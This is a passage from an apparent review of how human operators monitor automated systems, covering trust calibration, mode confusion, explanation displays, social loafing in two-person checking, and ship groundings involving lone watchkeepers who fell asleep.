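Now suppose that she loses confidence and comes to believe that she is right only 70% of the time, perhaps because she is anxious or blames herself for past mistakes. Neither the program nor her ability to hear faults has changed, but when the two disagree, she now thinks there is only an 11% chance that she is right. A further check seems to her worth about a third of its real value. She defers more to the program without trusting it any more than before, so a researcher who asked only about trust would miss the cause.

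The formula also suggests how Holland's participants could have followed the aid's accuracy without noticing it. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. In an invented example, a participant is right 70% of the time unaided. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches in 50% of the cases where she was wrong and 35% of those where she was right. With a perfect aid, she therefore switches in 50% of disagreements. With an aid no better than a coin toss, she was right in 70% of the disagreements, so she switches in only about 40% of them. She switches less often with the worse aid even though her policy and her opinion of the aid are the same in both cases. The difference of about ten percentage points is similar to the trends that Holland and colleagues measured, but they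 did not record how sure people were of each answer, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

### Knowing the odds and still overruling the system

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) provides real values for the formula. The researchers asked 160 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Everyone judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with a simulated facial recognition system. The system was right 95% of the time, and the researchers told participants this.

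People were right 82% of the time alone and 91% of the time with the system. They would have been right 95% of the time if they had always accepted its answer. If the system's errors were independent of theirs, it would be right in about 80% of disagreements.

The participants' own estimates supported almost the same conclusion. Before using the system, they estimated their unaided accuracy at 64% on average and the system's at 88%. With those values the formula again gives 80%, because the two underestimates cancel out. So on average they believed they had good reason to defer, but they still overruled the system too often. Most expected this, since 79% predicted that their accuracy with its help would be below 95%.

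The more people's trust in the system exceeded their self-confidence, the more they tended to improve. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.18 for trust alone and −0.17 for self-confidence alone. We would expect this pattern if people compare their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves, but the difference between the two leaves about 90% of the variation in improvement unexplained.

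### What an average leaves out

The formula must be used carefully when the system and the operator tend to make the same mistakes. If the program and the night operator both rely on a faulty vibration sensor, they may both conclude that a failing pump is healthy. Suppose the program is right 95% of the time and she is right 90% of the time, but both are wrong together in 3% of cases, rather than the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong rises from 0.6% to 3.3%, so their agreement should reassure her much less than she might think.

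A greater problem for someone using an opaque system is that *r* is an average. Suppose that nine cases in ten are ordinary, and the program is right in 98% of them. In the remaining tenth, perhaps because the pump has a new type of bearing, it is right only 68% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. If the operator is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case, the formula gives these results:

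| Kind of case | Program's accuracy | Chance that the program is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 84% |
| Unusual | 68% | 19% |
| All cases together | 95% | 68% |

An operator would trust her own judgement if she knew that the pump had an unusual bearing and that the program handled such bearings badly, but she would defer to the program if she knew only how well it does on average. Unusual cases make up only a tenth of all cases but a quarter of disagreements, so a disagreement is some evidence that the case is unusual.

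The operator may misjudge how often the system is right. Yang and colleagues had 75 people identify pictures they had seen before, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 trials, participants learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid. Failures changed trust more than successes did. A failure also reduced trust more if the person's final answer was wrong, and a success increased trust more if the person would have been wrong without the aid.

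It is a mistake to estimate a program's accuracy from the harm its errors cause. If the program wrongly rates a pump as healthy, it has made the same error whether or not the pump fails that night, but the operator will probably lose more trust if the pump fails. She can therefore overestimate the program's accuracy when its errors happen to do no harm, even if she notices them.

### When the operator does not know what the system is doing

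The formula also assumes that the operator knows what the system has decided. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their flight computers in the 1990s, showed that this is often untrue. Many automated systems have *modes*, settings that change how the system behaves and interprets instructions. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in. This can cause an *automation surprise*, in which the system does something she neither expected nor understands.

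One example may be the Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. The cause is not certain, but one leading explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where their entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times too fast. Both settings appeared in the same display window and differed by little more than a decimal point.

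Modes are hard to follow partly because they can change without a new command from the operator. For example, an autopilot may change mode when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude because of an instruction the pilot gave several minutes earlier. Sarter and Woods found that even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge of their flight computers, and that these gaps mattered most in unusual situations with little time to think.

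Something similar could happen at the power station. Suppose the night operator puts the cooling valve on manual and opens it fully, then resets an alarm, which returns the valve to automatic without her noticing. The controller closes the valve again. She may conclude that the valve is faulty, or that she made a mistake, when the controller is working as designed. Even an accurate view of the controller's reliability would not help her, because she is wrong about whether the valve is on manual or automatic.

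### Does it help to show more?

A display that shows the current mode or the position of the valve would address this problem directly. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparent displays, which let people see more of how an automated system works. The results were favourable overall but varied with the task and the way designers built the information into the display. In studies where people supervised the automation or responded to its proposals, transparency seemed to improve their performance and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental workload.

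A display can affect how well operators calibrate their trust. Gao and Lee used data from an experiment in which some operators of the pasteurisation plant heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the system, and others heard unrelated noise. Those with the meaningful sound had better-calibrated trust. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, they closed half the gap between their belief and the automation's true ability at each step, while those with noise closed a tenth. After five steps, 3% of the original error would remain with the sound and 59% with the noise.

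Displaying the system's confidence in each case addresses the problem with averages. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches in icing conditions. A decision aid advised them on how to respond. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

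The pilots could feel and see how the aircraft responded, so they had evidence that did not come from the aid. A confidence display may be most useful when it prompts the operator to pay attention to such evidence. The displayed confidence also has to be accurate. If the program is 99% confident about the new type of bearing because it was never trained on that type, displaying its confidence will make matters worse.

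Another approach is to tell people in advance what the system does well and badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail when detecting fake reviews or classifying satellite images and birds. The descriptions could help people spot its failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate. For the night operator, a note saying "often wrong about the new bearings" would be more useful than the 95% figure. But someone must first discover the weakness, and tests may miss a rare one.

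Explanations of individual answers have a more mixed record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI recommendations for judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

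*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers and were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence. Explanations can therefore help or hurt an operator's judgment of a system, depending on whether their wording reflects how likely the system is to be wrong.

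Explanations can also make an answer easier to check. In maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that an explanation reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much less work. It made little difference when the task was easy. This fits the rule for checking, since more checks are worthwhile when each takes less effort. But an explanation that merely sounds reasonable makes the operator think failure is less likely, so she checks less.

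### An explanation comes from the system too

A lone operator has a particular reason for caution, because an explanation can be consistent with a wrong rating. Suppose the diagnostic program explains that it rated pump 2 healthy because the pump's vibration is low. If the vibration sensor has come loose from the pump, the rating is wrong, but the explanation is still consistent with it.

A convincing explanation should persuade her only to the extent that the program gives one more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In the earlier disagreement, the program had a 68% chance of being right. If it gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its correct ratings but only 45% of its wrong ones, then a convincing explanation raises that chance to 81%. If it also gives one for 90% of its wrong ratings, the chance stays at 68%. She is unlikely to know which case describes her program, because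 she would need a record of its explanations for ratings that turned out to be wrong.

The operator can still use the explanation to decide what to check. It refers to the vibration reading, which she can test by putting her hand on the pump or looking at how the sensor is attached. Either check gives her evidence from outside the program, which she can't get by rereading the explanation or asking the program whether it is sure.

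## Does a second person catch what a lone operator misses?

Employers and lawmakers often treat a second person as a safeguard against an automated system's errors. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications. Uber, by contrast, had cut the number of operators in its self-driving test cars from two to one before a fatal crash in 2018. Experiments suggest that a second person helps less than one would expect, but these experiments leave out much of what a colleague does.

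### Two students at one screen

After her study of students working alone, Skitka compared 48 single students with 48 pairs on the same simulated flying task. Everyone had the automated aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student acted as the pilot, tracking the target and pressing all the buttons. The other, the co-pilot, helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

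Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all the crews, students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six.

The study is good evidence that the partners did not act as two independent monitors, but weak evidence that a partner is no help at all. On average, a crew missed 31% of the unannounced events, or 1.85 events. If the co-pilot had watched as well as the pilot, and independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 events. Given how widely the scores varied, 48 crews of each kind would very probably have revealed a difference that large, but could easily have failed to reveal a difference of half an event.

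Skitka also varied the training. She told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The three groups averaged 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 commission errors, and only the third group's average was significantly lower than the others. For half the crews, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction, which made no difference.

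Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. This may be because a student who remembers the warning can check the gauge named in an instruction, but has no cue where to look when the aid gives no alert.

The co-pilots were in a poor position to help. The multiplication problems divided their attention, just as the joystick divided the pilots' attention. A co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red also had to tell the pilot, who then had at most ten seconds to press the button. Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA Ames in which two-person crews of real pilots made the same kinds of error, but that study had no lone pilots for comparison.

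### Why partners may check less

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it with others. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. But the presence of others can also improve performance. In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that it strengthens whatever response a person is already most inclined to make. On that theory, a colleague's presence would lead a careful operator to check more, and an operator who usually follows the program to follow it more readily.

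People may put less effort into a shared task without being lazy. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite the view of the psychologists Karau and Williams that people work at a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to affect the result. One diligent person can usually check an automated system completely, so a second person's checks can seem unnecessary.

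The rule for when a check is worth making leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a colleague joins the night operator, and either of them can spend two minutes listening to pump 2. As before, listening catches 80% of faults and saves four minutes of repair work on average if nobody else checks. If she expects her colleague to catch half the faults anyway, her own check saves only two minutes, which is as long as it takes. If she expects him to catch more than half, she will skip it.

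Her colleague can reason about her in the same way. They could each end up catching only half of the faults, and together they would then miss a quarter, assuming that their misses are independent. Alone, she would have listened every time and missed only a fifth. They could agree that one of them will always listen, but then they would do exactly as well as she did alone.

### Measuring the loss

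Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how often people check an automated system's diagnoses when they have a partner. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, spent about 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals and changed coolant by hand while an automatic process diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers, one after another. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings.

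Some participants were solely responsible for this monitoring. Others shared it with a partner at the next workstation and knew that only the team's performance would count. A partition separated the partners, and the researchers told them not to talk.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
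| Both members of a pair together | 125 | 87% |

Members of a pair checked significantly less than people working alone, although they did not report significantly less motivation. An operator may therefore not notice that she has started to rely on a colleague.

The paper's figures indicate that loafing removed roughly half of the reliability that a second person should add, although its abstract concludes that loafing can "fully compensate" for it. A lone participant left 32 diagnoses unchecked and a pair left 19. Two people who each checked as often as a lone participant, and skipped cases independently, would have left about seven. The pairs' remaining advantage was not statistically significant, but the study had too few participants to rule it out.

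The pairs had a clear lead only for about the first eight minutes. After that, lone participants checked more often and members of pairs checked less, and most of the lead disappeared. The increase among lone participants is surprising, since the automation never failed and they had good reason to grow complacent. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the checks may have become easier with practice.

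Because the automation never failed, this experiment measured checks but not missed failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that measured both. People who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer checks than people working alone, and found 25% fewer failures. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, pairs did no better than one person.

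But loafing disappeared when partners expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Each then monitored about as well as a person working alone, and the pair did better than either could have alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), had similarly found that people with a partner checked less unless they knew that someone would track their own monitoring. People seem to loaf because nobody will know how well each of them checked, rather than because they have a partner.

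Loafing might explain the result for Skitka's pairs, since her co-pilots had no buttons and left no record of how well they had watched. But as Cymek and colleagues point out, Skitka did not measure how much each student monitored, so other explanations are possible.

### The arithmetic of a second check

If one person misses 10% of failures, and a second person independently misses 10%, together they miss only 1%. Engineers use the same calculation for backup components, but it underestimates the risk if a single cause can disable them all. For example, in July 1989 an engine exploded on a United Airlines DC-10, and the shrapnel cut all three of its hydraulic systems.

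People who work together are rarely independent. In 1983 Swain and Guttmann published a handbook of human reliability for the nuclear industry, with formulas for this problem. Let *N* be the chance that either person, working separately, misses a failure. If the first person has missed it, the chance that the second misses it too is

- *N* if there is no dependence between them
- (1 + 19*N*) / 20 if dependence is low
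- (1 + 6*N*) / 7 if it is moderate
- (1 + *N*) / 2 if it is high
- 1 if it is complete

With *N* at 10%, the formulas give these results:

| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed | Chance that both miss | Miss rate at which a pair is no better than one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 32% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% | 27% |
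| High | 55% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The last column shows how high loafing could push each partner's miss rate before the pair did as badly as one person who works alone and misses 10%. For independent partners the figure is about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. A pair can therefore tolerate a good deal of loafing if the partners make different mistakes, but much less if they tend to make the same ones.

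The formulas are conventions for estimation, and an analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. If an oil sensor is faulty, dependence is almost complete between two operators reading the same screen, but probably low if one of them reads the thermometer on the pipe. Having the second person check a separate instrument may therefore help more than having them read the same screen more carefully.

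The loss that Cymek measured in 2018 is close to the point at which adding a second person stops helping. Someone who finds 90% of failures alone, and 25% fewer with a partner, finds 67.5% and misses 32.5%. If two such people's misses are independent, the pair misses 10.6% of failures, slightly more than the 10% that one person misses alone.

A second person does help if each finds fewer failures to begin with. Someone who finds 70% alone would find 52.5% with a partner, but two such partners would find 77% between them if their misses were independent. A loss of 25% cancels the benefit of an independent partner only if a lone person finds at least 89% of failures. If Cymek's lone participants found fewer than that, loafing by itself cannot explain why the pairs did no better. The partners must also have tended to miss the same failures, unless the experiments were too small to detect a modest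 gain.

Adding still more people can make matters worse. In 2004 Scott Sagan argued that extra guards might make nuclear sites less secure. According to Cymek and colleagues' summary of his calculation, if each added person makes every crew member about 15% less reliable, two or three people do better than one, but a larger crew eventually does worse.

If one person catches 90% of failures, and each added person lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, the crew as a whole misses 10% of failures with one person, 6.3% with two, 6.4% with three, 9.2% with four and 16.8% with five. The 15-point drop is an assumption, and the calculation also treats each person's misses as independent. Even so, it gives a reason to prefer two people to one and to avoid adding a fifth.

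### What a colleague does besides watching

The partners in Cymek's 2016 experiment were not allowed to talk, whereas airlines train pilots to talk a great deal. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe this training, which teaches crews to make full use of the people, equipment and information available to them. In one technique, a pilot says what he intends to do before doing it. The other pilot confirms that the action fits the plan, and both then check that it has the intended result.

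Telling a colleague about an action before taking it could prevent a commission error. If the diagnostic program advises the night operator to stop pump 2, she might tell a colleague that she is about to do so, and he might ask whether the noise is coming from pump 1. He could ask this even if he hadn't been monitoring the pumps. She may also notice the mistake herself when she says her intention aloud, before he replies.

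Pilots also learn to watch for signs that a colleague has too much to do, and to take over some of the work. With six alarms on the screen, one operator could phone the engineer while the other dealt with the cooling valve. A colleague can confirm afterwards what the screens showed. The night operator might also mention a vague doubt about a pump to someone in the room, though she would not wake an engineer to discuss it.

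None of this happens automatically. Airlines developed the training after accidents with several people in the cockpit, including one in which a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel. Some captains were used to making decisions alone, and the industry spent two decades working out which teamwork habits it could teach and test. Shively and colleagues describe good practice here but do not measure how many errors a partner catches.

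### Flying the cruise with one pilot

Aviation regulators have had to consider whether equipment could replace a second pilot. European rules require two pilots on jet airliners. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. A later step, *single-pilot operations*, might use one pilot for the whole flight.

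The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the first by asking what would change in scenarios from fuel leaks to unruly passengers if only one pilot was at the controls.

The report identified no technology or procedure that could fully replace cross-checking by a second pilot. Aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but a lone pilot would have to check the rest of his own work. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone while dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport for a diversion. He corrected the mistake only after his colleague returned and they went through the decision together. The colleague helped catch an error of judgement, whereas the laboratory experiments tested only whether people noticed a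 failure or an incorrect instruction. However, this is a single case, and the report does not give the rate at which crews of two make the same mistake.

A colleague also notices when a pilot becomes ill. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, crew members took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. Sensors can track a pilot's eyes or heart rate, but a colleague can also see sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical input, and can ask what is wrong. A cabin attendant who looked in every 15 minutes might come too late. Loafing may matter less here, because a pilot can notice that the person in the next seat is unwell without deliberately checking.

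A fully alert second pilot who can take over during breaks is hard to replace. The researchers assumed that a pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours and would have to stay strapped in throughout. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, and a pilot who could not wait would leave nobody fully alert at the controls.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, cruising with one pilot could not be shown to be as safe as cruising with two. This does not establish how dangerous the practice would be. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could assess whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot.

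EASA is now concentrating on advanced cockpit technology for crews of two. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency had planned to decide on reduced crews by 2027. ALPA's *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) warns that pressure for smaller crews remains. ALPA is a pilots' union, so it has its members' jobs to protect as well as their safety.

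It is hard to measure what a second pilot adds from accident records. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration announced that it would stop allowing one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents about twice as often as some other Cessna jets also flown by one pilot. Both groups had only one pilot, so the figure compares aircraft and their operators rather than crew sizes. The agency also found incomplete training records and falsified pilot checks, so poor training may account for part of the difference.

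A colleague asleep nearby may not be much use in an emergency. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, tested five crews in an airliner simulator. For three of them, an airport closure interrupted the rest period, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In one of these crews, the pilot who had just woken up judged himself unfit to act. His colleague dealt with the fire successfully on his own, but reported that it took more effort. Earlier research suggests grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes.

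According to the final report, four out of five crews (80%) in this experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. The pilots rated their fatigue and boredom higher during that period than before or after it. But they also had less to do then, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of being alone and having little to do.

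## What do long hours alone do to attention and mood?

An operator who works alone all night is usually doing a dull job. If her attention fails, the cause may be the dullness, the late hour or the solitude, and investigators can seldom tell which after an accident. Psychologists know a good deal about the effects of monotonous monitoring and lost sleep, but much less about the effects of solitude.

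### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more echoes the longer they watched. To study the problem, Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, pressing a key when it occasionally took a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

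In 2008 Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching for rare events is hard and stressful work. After demanding tasks of this kind, people typically report a high mental workload, more distress than before, and less energy and motivation. In one experiment, people spent an hour watching for changes in the symbols on a map, and their distress rose by nearly one standard deviation. A rise of that size would take an average person to a level that only about one in six had exceeded at the start.

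Warm attributed the decrement to sustained effort, which he thought used up the limited supply that attention draws on. In 2013, Peter Hancock attributed it instead to the experiments, arguing that typical laboratory displays bore people and give them no control. A simulation of drone control fits his view, because the decrement disappeared when participants who spotted a target could destroy it with a mouse click. The night operator at the power station might therefore need a rest if Warm is right, or something to do if Hancock is.

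### Two hours with four drones

Real operators usually have several jobs at once. In a simulation at the University of Central Florida, 131 psychology students each supervised four drones for two hours while software chose the routes. The students had something to do about twice a minute, such as acknowledging a warning light.

The students' two main tasks were to count green diamonds among other shapes on an image and to decide whether the automation had marked the right tanks as enemies. Friendly and enemy tanks looked much alike. The automation recommended an answer each time, and it was right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% for the other 64.

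The students' engagement fell by 1.3 standard deviations, a very large drop, but their distress did not rise, and they rated the workload at only about 36 out of 100. The researchers call this state *passive fatigue*, which comes from having too little to do. So monitoring is not always distressing, although the students with the less reliable automation reported more work and more worry.

Accuracy on the counting task showed no lasting decline, but accuracy on the tank task did fall for a time. The table shows how far it moved from its level in the first quarter of an hour, in standard deviations:

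| Minutes | With 86.7% reliable automation | With 60% reliable automation |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

In most laboratory vigils, the decline comes within 20 to 30 minutes. Here the sustained decline came later, and it was longer and deeper with the poor automation. The students recovered at the end, when they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the ends of their routes, and they probably made a last effort. If so, part of the earlier decline was a loss of motivation rather than ability.

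These figures are rough because each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind. Both groups did about equally badly between 75 and 90 minutes, which may mean the images were harder then, but no group started fresh at that point for comparison.

The researchers had expected tired students to accept the automation's answers more often, to save effort. Agreement with the automation showed no clear trend on the counting task but fell on the tank task, especially when the automation was poor. Given the automation's accuracy, students agreed too often at first and too seldom by the end. The researchers suggest that judging the automation's advice is a task in itself, and that tired people drop it. Some students may also have been guessing, which would lower agreement, as would rejecting the advice after a careful look.

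This result may not apply to the oil controller at the power station. The students had to click to accept or reject the advice, so rejecting it took little extra effort. The night operator relies on her controller by doing nothing, and tiredness could make that more tempting. In a driving simulator, for example, fatigued drivers were more likely to switch the automation on. The students did show something like this neglect after the first 45 minutes, when they let more images expire unopened, however reliable the automation was.

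No personality trait predicted how well the students performed, so the results give employers little help in choosing people suited to such work. Extraverts tended to be slightly less engaged by the end.

### Boredom, fatigue and loneliness

People can be bored without being tired or alone. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) describes airline crews who reported that their attention had lapsed, even though each pilot had a colleague in the next seat. They blamed quiet, droning noise, monotony and familiarity, and the lapses were often unrelated to fatigue.

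Satellite controllers may also work in teams. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021), in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, describe whole shifts of routine contacts with spacecraft, often in windowless rooms. They suspect that boredom and disturbed body clocks make errors more likely, but found little research on satellite controllers themselves.

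Fatigue can mean sleepiness or disengagement. People who have slept too little, or who are awake at the wrong hour, will be sleepy in almost any job, and sleep helps with this. Even well-rested people may disengage when they have too little to do, in which case more varied work may help.

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking the company one wants, and people can be alone for hours without feeling it. The drone researchers measured engagement, distress and worry, but not loneliness.

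In advice about officers who fall asleep on watch, the Norwegian Maritime Authority lists poor rest, the time of day, monotonous tasks, bad air and long watches, and also mentions who else is on the bridge. Most of these conditions would make an officer sleepy whether or not he was alone.

### Months of isolation

If isolation by itself harmed performance, we would expect to see the effect in people cut off for months. Jürgen Sauer, Robert Hockey and David Wastell studied three Russian cosmonauts during a simulated mission to the Mir space station and members of a French expedition wintering in Antarctica. Both groups ran a simulated life-support system on a computer.

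*Stress and Cognition* (Bourne and Yaroush, 2003), a review for NASA, reports that the cosmonauts' performance got worse at times but was mostly acceptably high in the absence of emergencies. It reports only small declines on cognitive tasks in the Antarctic group.

Three people are too few to rule out a serious effect. By a standard calculation, a researcher who compared three people's scores before and after isolation would have only about one chance in four of detecting a change as large as the drone students' loss of engagement. Testing the same three people many times measures each of them more accurately, but not people in general.

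Acceptable scores can also hide a change in how people work. Hockey argued in 1997 that tired people save effort by lowering their own standards. A night operator might keep the oil temperature on target but stop looking ahead for signs of trouble, and her results would look the same until something went wrong.

Bourne and Yaroush conclude that people perform well in isolation if they are well prepared and know it will end. This is mildly reassuring, since a night shift has a known end. However, they warn that the studies do not show what happens when an emergency interrupts long isolation, the situation that matters most for the night operator.

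In a review of people living in long-term isolation, Jürgen Zulley concluded that sleep, mood and vigilance can suffer when people's biological rhythms fall out of sync, and he recommended a strict 24-hour schedule. Some apparent effects of isolation may therefore come from a disturbed body clock.

The cosmonauts and the Antarctic party were isolated in groups, with few people to talk to and no way to leave. The studies are therefore better evidence about confinement than about a person who spends a shift alone and then goes home.

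### NCL Salten

The 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore near Trondheim, Norway, at 05:06 on 22 May 2025, while travelling at about 16 knots. It stopped seven metres from a cabin, according to *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025). None of the 16 people on board was hurt. As of July 2026, the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) had no report on the grounding in its *Published reports*, so the facts come mainly from the police, a port inspection and a court case.

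The evidence is clearest about sleep. The second officer of a ship that ran aground in Trondheim told investigators that he had fallen asleep alone on watch, according to the Norwegian police (Politiet, 2025). NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026) reports that he denies being negligent. The captain had gone off watch five hours before the grounding.

The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that inspectors confirmed the watch alarm was off. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, the captain had taken the key with him at midnight, so nobody else could switch the alarm on. The prosecutors' charges alleged that he had switched it off, and in court he admitted failing to switch it on.

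The captain told the court that a problem with the ship's cargo and depth in the water had taken up his attention, even during the handover, and that he forgot the alarm. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that the court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence. His lapse resembles those in the complacency experiments, where another task competed for attention. It had nothing to do with being alone, since he had been discussing the problem with a mate.

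The Norwegian Maritime Authority thought that a working alarm might have prevented the grounding. The captain's lawyer argued that the ship's speed could have made the alarm useless. A watch alarm sounds when the officer has not responded for a set interval, which international standards allow to be from 3 to 12 minutes. At 16 knots, a ship covers about 1.5 km in 3 minutes and nearly 6 km in 12. If the officer had been asleep for much longer than the interval, the alarm would probably have woken him in time, but the published facts do not establish when he fell asleep.

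In 2020 the skipper of the fishing boat Stian-Andre fell asleep while an automatic system steered along a planned route without requiring him to do anything. The boat hit a fish farm and later sank. In NSIA's *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre outside Øksfjord* (2021), investigators concluded that steering by hand near port would have helped keep him awake.

In April 2025 the captain of the Eileen Rita was also alone at the controls with the autopilot on when he fell asleep and the boat struck an island near Boston. He had slept only eight hours in the previous 48, according to Baird Maritime's *Captain’s exhaustion ends in fishing vessel grounding*. He was tired from lack of sleep, but the autopilot let him sit down without steering and kept the boat going after he dozed off. There was no watch alarm. US investigators said one might have woken him if set to a suitable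 interval. He thought he had been asleep for about ten minutes, so a 12-minute setting would have been too long.

### Solong

The container ship Solong left Grangemouth in Scotland on the evening of 9 March 2025. According to the MAIB's interim findings, the master went to bed at about 23:00 and returned at 07:00 as the lone watchkeeper (IIMS, *MAIB publishes interim report on North Sea collision*). At 09:47 Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate at 16 knots (gCaptain, *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*). One of Solong's crew is missing and presumed dead.

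The interim findings do not show whether the master was asleep, or what the autopilot and watch alarm contributed. The time of day is an unlikely explanation, since it was mid-morning and he had had eight hours off watch. Monotony is more plausible, because Solong was on a regular trade route and had held almost the same course since 01:30.

Visibility varied between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. At Solong's speed, somebody looking out of the window would have had about one to seven and a half minutes to see the tanker and avoid it. Even an alert watchkeeper would have needed radar for a comfortable margin. A watch alarm with a 12-minute interval might not have restored the watchkeeper's attention in time.

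### Does solitude itself matter?

Working alone for an hour or two does not seem to make people stop checking. Cymek's participants who worked alone checked more as time went on. The airliner simulation could not separate the effects of being alone from those of having little to do.

Solitude may matter more when someone is struggling to stay awake. In October 2024, the chief officer of the cargo ship Kairit, who had been on watch since midnight, fell asleep at about 05:05 off the Swedish coast after sending a crew member away on a routine safety check, according to the Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025). According to a post in an online forum, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, which has not been officially confirmed, the lookout on NCL Salten had gone off watch at 04:20, 46 minutes before the grounding.

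If an officer dozes off with a lookout present, the lookout can wake him, and there may be no accident to investigate. Accident records will therefore contain many officers who fell asleep alone, even if company does nothing to keep people awake. For this reason, these cases do not show that a lookout's departure makes officers fall asleep.

The Norwegian Maritime Authority says an officer may sometimes be the only lookout in daylight, if a risk assessment allows it. Daylight helps the officer see other ships, but it does not reliably indicate how sleepy he is. NCL Salten ran aground at 05:06, about an hour after sunrise but close to the time when the body clock makes people sleepiest.

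The same authority describes a 2008 grounding in good visibility and a calm sea. The lookout had left the bridge 20 minutes earlier, and the mate fell asleep in his chair shortly before eight in the morning, just after finishing a private phone call.

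## Does anxiety make an operator rely on the system more or less?

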